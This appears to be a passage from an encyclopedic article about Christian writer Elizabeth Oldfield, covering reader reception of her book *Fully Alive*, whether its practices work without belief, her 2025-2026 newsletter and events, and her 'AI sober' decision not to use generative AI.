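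Most of these reviewers were clergy or wrote for Christian publications, so their reviews don't show how the book's intended readers received it. There is a little evidence from elsewhere, including Elizabeth Wainwright's sympathetic article *Finding steadiness of soul* (2025) in the environmental magazine Resurgence & Ecologist. Oliver Burkeman, who writes about time and productivity for a general audience, endorsed the book on the publisher's page, Hachette's *Fully Alive*, though publishers print only favourable comments.

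Ordinary readers were freer with criticism, though about four in five of the 542 Goodreads ratings for *Fully Alive* were four or five stars. One reader found the book increasingly repetitive and rejected what they took to be its claim that people marry later because they are less willing to commit. Several others thought the chapter on lust was the weakest. Another reader thought the brackets around God were disrespectful and complained that Oldfield put Christianity on a level with other faiths. Another objected to the near absence of the cross, called the book "too utilitarian" and wrote, "You can't merely use Christian beliefs."

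### Do the practices need the beliefs?

That reader and Damiani made much the same objection, and it is the most serious one the book faces. It depends partly on what the practices are meant to achieve. If the aim is to free people from sin in the full Christian sense, Damiani's conclusion follows from his theology, but readers who don't share that theology have no reason to accept it. Oldfield has the more modest hope that such readers will become calmer, kinder and less isolated.

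For that purpose, some of the practices depend on belief much more than others. The tech sabbath hardly depends on it, because an atheist who turns off a phone for a day gets the same quiet and can agree that people are worth more than what they produce.

Loving one's enemies is harder. Oldfield told Pressler that having it as a commandment helps, and that because God loves her enemies, she isn't allowed to rule anyone out. She pointed out to Lambert that Gandhi, a Hindu, used similar methods to stay steady under threat, so the practice can work without Christian belief, though his example doesn't show that it works without religion.

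Belovedness, the remedy for envy, loses the most when God is left out. Oldfield believes that the love people are looking for is in God and reaches them through others. A reader who doesn't believe in God may still have the love of friends and family, but some readers have very little of that, and they may need the chapter most.

Oldfield has conceded part of the objection. She is sceptical of "community for the sake of community", and thinks many communes of the 1960s and 1970s collapsed because their members had an unrealistic view of human nature. She told Pressler that a group needs a big idea that makes its sacrifices worthwhile, but "it doesn't have to be religion", and gave the example of polyamorous friends held together by a Marxist politics of liberation. Her view that a demanding practice needs some conviction behind it, even if not a Christian one, is awkward for a book addressed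 to people who aren't sure what they believe.

Her own life is only partial evidence that practice can come before belief. She returned to faith through the company and habits of Christians while she still had doubts, but she had been a believer before, so her experience may not apply to someone who never was. The 2016 Theos review had found that group worship was more closely linked to well-being than belief was, but most people who worship in groups also believe, so the finding can't separate practice from belief.

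Heschel criticized Philo because he recommended the sabbath to outsiders for its benefits. The same criticism applies to much of *Fully Alive*, which recommends Christian habits to outsiders in a similar way, even though Oldfield sides with Heschel. She seems to have noticed the problem, because the crucifixion is the one part of Christianity that she refused to recommend for its benefits.

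## Her work in 2025 and 2026, and her decision not to use generative AI

Oldfield spent much of the first half of 2025 promoting *Fully Alive*. On 27 March she told her newsletter subscribers about the paperback and an American tour. In her post of 30 April, "Fragments from America", she shared the poems, prose and music she had taken on tour, and asked how people should live when "what we fear most may happen". She followed the tour with a paperback launch, an event in Exeter and a book club on Zoom in May and June.

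She describes the newsletter's subjects as "Spirituality, poetry, plants". Some posts develop arguments from the book, such as one in May 2025 on why individualism is a sin. Others respond to the news, and when Rachel Reeves, the chancellor of the exchequer, cried in public that July, Oldfield pointed out that Jesus had wept too and suggested that more leaders should. In 2026 she published "A Tale of Two Communes", in which her household compared experiences with a polycule, a group of people connected by polyamorous relationships.

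On her website, Elizabeth Oldfield describes her newsletter as a "Bestseller in Philosophy" on Substack. *Fully Alive by Elizabeth Oldfield*, from the newsletter database Reletter, lists 88 issues by spring 2026 and shows the newsletter at 51st and 106th in two of Substack's charts. Neither source gives the number of subscribers, so it is hard to tell how many a "bestseller" has.

### Events and current roles

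Her most substantial event of 2026 was an online conversation on 7 May with Curt Thompson, an American psychiatrist who writes about spirituality and psychology. Thompson draws on interpersonal neurobiology, a school of thought which holds that a mind exists partly between people. In *The Mind Between Us*, Oldfield (2026) wrote that this idea "blew my (relational) mind". She valued it as another way of describing how much people depend on each other, and passed on Thompson's caution that it has no more authority than other ways. The caution seems right, because the studies of attachment and trauma that Thompson cited can show that relationships shape a mind, which is a weaker claim than saying the mind is partly made of them.

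Thompson also addressed people whom relationships have damaged, a group that *Fully Alive* can be hard on. He said his patients usually come wanting relief from symptoms such as depression or panic, and don't realise that it will require them to move closer to other people, even though other people hurt them. He compared them to someone who needs water but has only ever drunk contaminated water. His remedy is the "Confessional Communities" he has set up, where people tell their stories more truthfully and others listen without judging. Oldfield recognised this from her household and from interviewing guests on The Sacred.

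She kept the recording for paying subscribers, partly on a hunch that people speak more honestly when there is "some kind of barrier to entry". The rest of the newsletter was free for the time being. Fewer readers had chosen to pay than she thought she needed, but she still felt the arrangement was right and called it an attempt to "subvert the logic of the content-machine slightly".

In her lecture at the University of Leicester, Oldfield returned to the question of whether Christian practices are useful without Christian beliefs. The announcement, Elizabeth Oldfield's *University of Leicester Lecture*, promised "tools and spiritual technologies" for turbulent times, whether or not the audience felt drawn to Christianity's metaphysical claims. She had taken the same approach in the book. The announcement also mentioned "what looks like" a growing openness to religion among young people.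 Oldfield had discussed that subject on The Sacred in May 2025 with Lamorna Ash, who had written a book about young converts to Christianity.

The third event on her website was the first Understory Festival, held at Washington National Cathedral from 28 to 30 May 2026. It was hosted by Comment, a magazine where she has been a contributing editor. According to Washington National Cathedral's *An Evening of Music, Testimony, and Conversation with Comment Magazine*, the festival was about how to "rehumanize our common life" and renew trust between people and within institutions. So many people wanted places that Comment had to limit the Friday dinner to contributors and patrons. The entry on her website, *The Understory Festival (Washington D.C.)*, gives the dates but not her role.

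The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke interviewed Oldfield for his monthly Silk Road Seminar in September 2025. She talked about tending to the soul and "How to Form a Commune" on the American podcast Pantsuit Politics, probably early in 2026.

Oldfield was still coaching organisations and individuals when Vervaeke (2025) introduced her to his audience. Her website biography, which she last changed in February 2026, lists her current roles as host of The Sacred and chair of the board of Larger Us. It leaves out her fellowship at Theos and her position at Comment, so it is unclear whether she still holds them. It doesn't mention a second book, but this is weak evidence about her plans because it doesn't mention *Fully Alive* either.

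### AI sober

The technology that troubled Oldfield most in *Fully Alive* was the phone. Two episodes of The Sacred from early 2025 covered related worries. In one, from February, the actor and presenter Jameela Jamil discussed algorithms and echo chambers. These algorithms select what people see online, whereas generative AI produces new text, images or sound on request.

The second episode, on 19 March, was titled "Could Machines Ever Replace Mothers?" Oldfield's guest was Chine McDonald, her successor at Theos, who had made a four-part documentary podcast with Madeleine Pennington, *Motherhood vs The Machine*, using motherhood as a case study in what it means to be human. In the podcast's trailer, Theos acknowledged that technology has always changed the work of mothers, from the feeding bottle to the breast pump, and asked what would become of motherhood's humanity if artificial wombs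 arrived.

On 12 June 2025, Oldfield published a newsletter post called "5 reasons I'm AI Sober". In its summary, she described herself as pro-human, pro-humanities and pro-human relationships, and wrote that "my values won't let me use generative AI, right now". She asked readers for their reflections.

Others use the phrase too. In *why I am AI sober*, the artist, writer and teacher melmitchelljackson applies it to giving up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, while still using some other kinds of machine learning. Oldfield's wording also allows software that doesn't generate anything, such as a spam filter.

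Her objection rests on her values, so better chatbots wouldn't address it. A chatbot that could write a moving letter to a friend might trouble someone who is "pro-human relationships" more than one that wrote a clumsy letter. But the values she names don't obviously rule out every use. Asking a chatbot to reformat a spreadsheet, for example, doesn't seem to harm anyone's relationships. Giving up generative AI altogether needs a further reason, and the word "sober" suggests that she may find it easier to abstain than to cut down, as some people do. That would fit with her experience of deleting social media and reinstalling it several times a day, though the connection is an inference.

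On 25 June Oldfield published "What to do if you can't go AI Sober", which offered "some questions to help you stay loyal to your values as AI accelerates". An office worker whose manager expects staff to draft emails with a chatbot, for example, can't easily abstain. Going by the values in Oldfield's first post, the worker could reasonably use the chatbot to confirm a room booking, because no relationship depends on who chose the words. The worker could still write an apology to a colleague alone, since part of its worth is that the sender took the trouble to find the words.

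She presented both posts as about personal conduct. Neither post's title or summary mentions regulation or the safety of AI systems, and the phrase "as AI accelerates" treats the pace of development as something to live with rather than change.

By about early July, the first post had 86 likes and 15 comments, making it the third most liked of the 12 posts she had published since the start of February. The second had 35 likes and seven comments. These numbers are small, but more readers seem to have responded to a personal refusal than to advice on compromise.

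The words "right now" left Oldfield free to change her mind, and it is unclear whether she still avoids using generative AI. None of the four latest posts that Reletter listed in spring 2026 had AI in its title or subtitle, and her remark that May about the "content-machine" was about how she charges for her writing.
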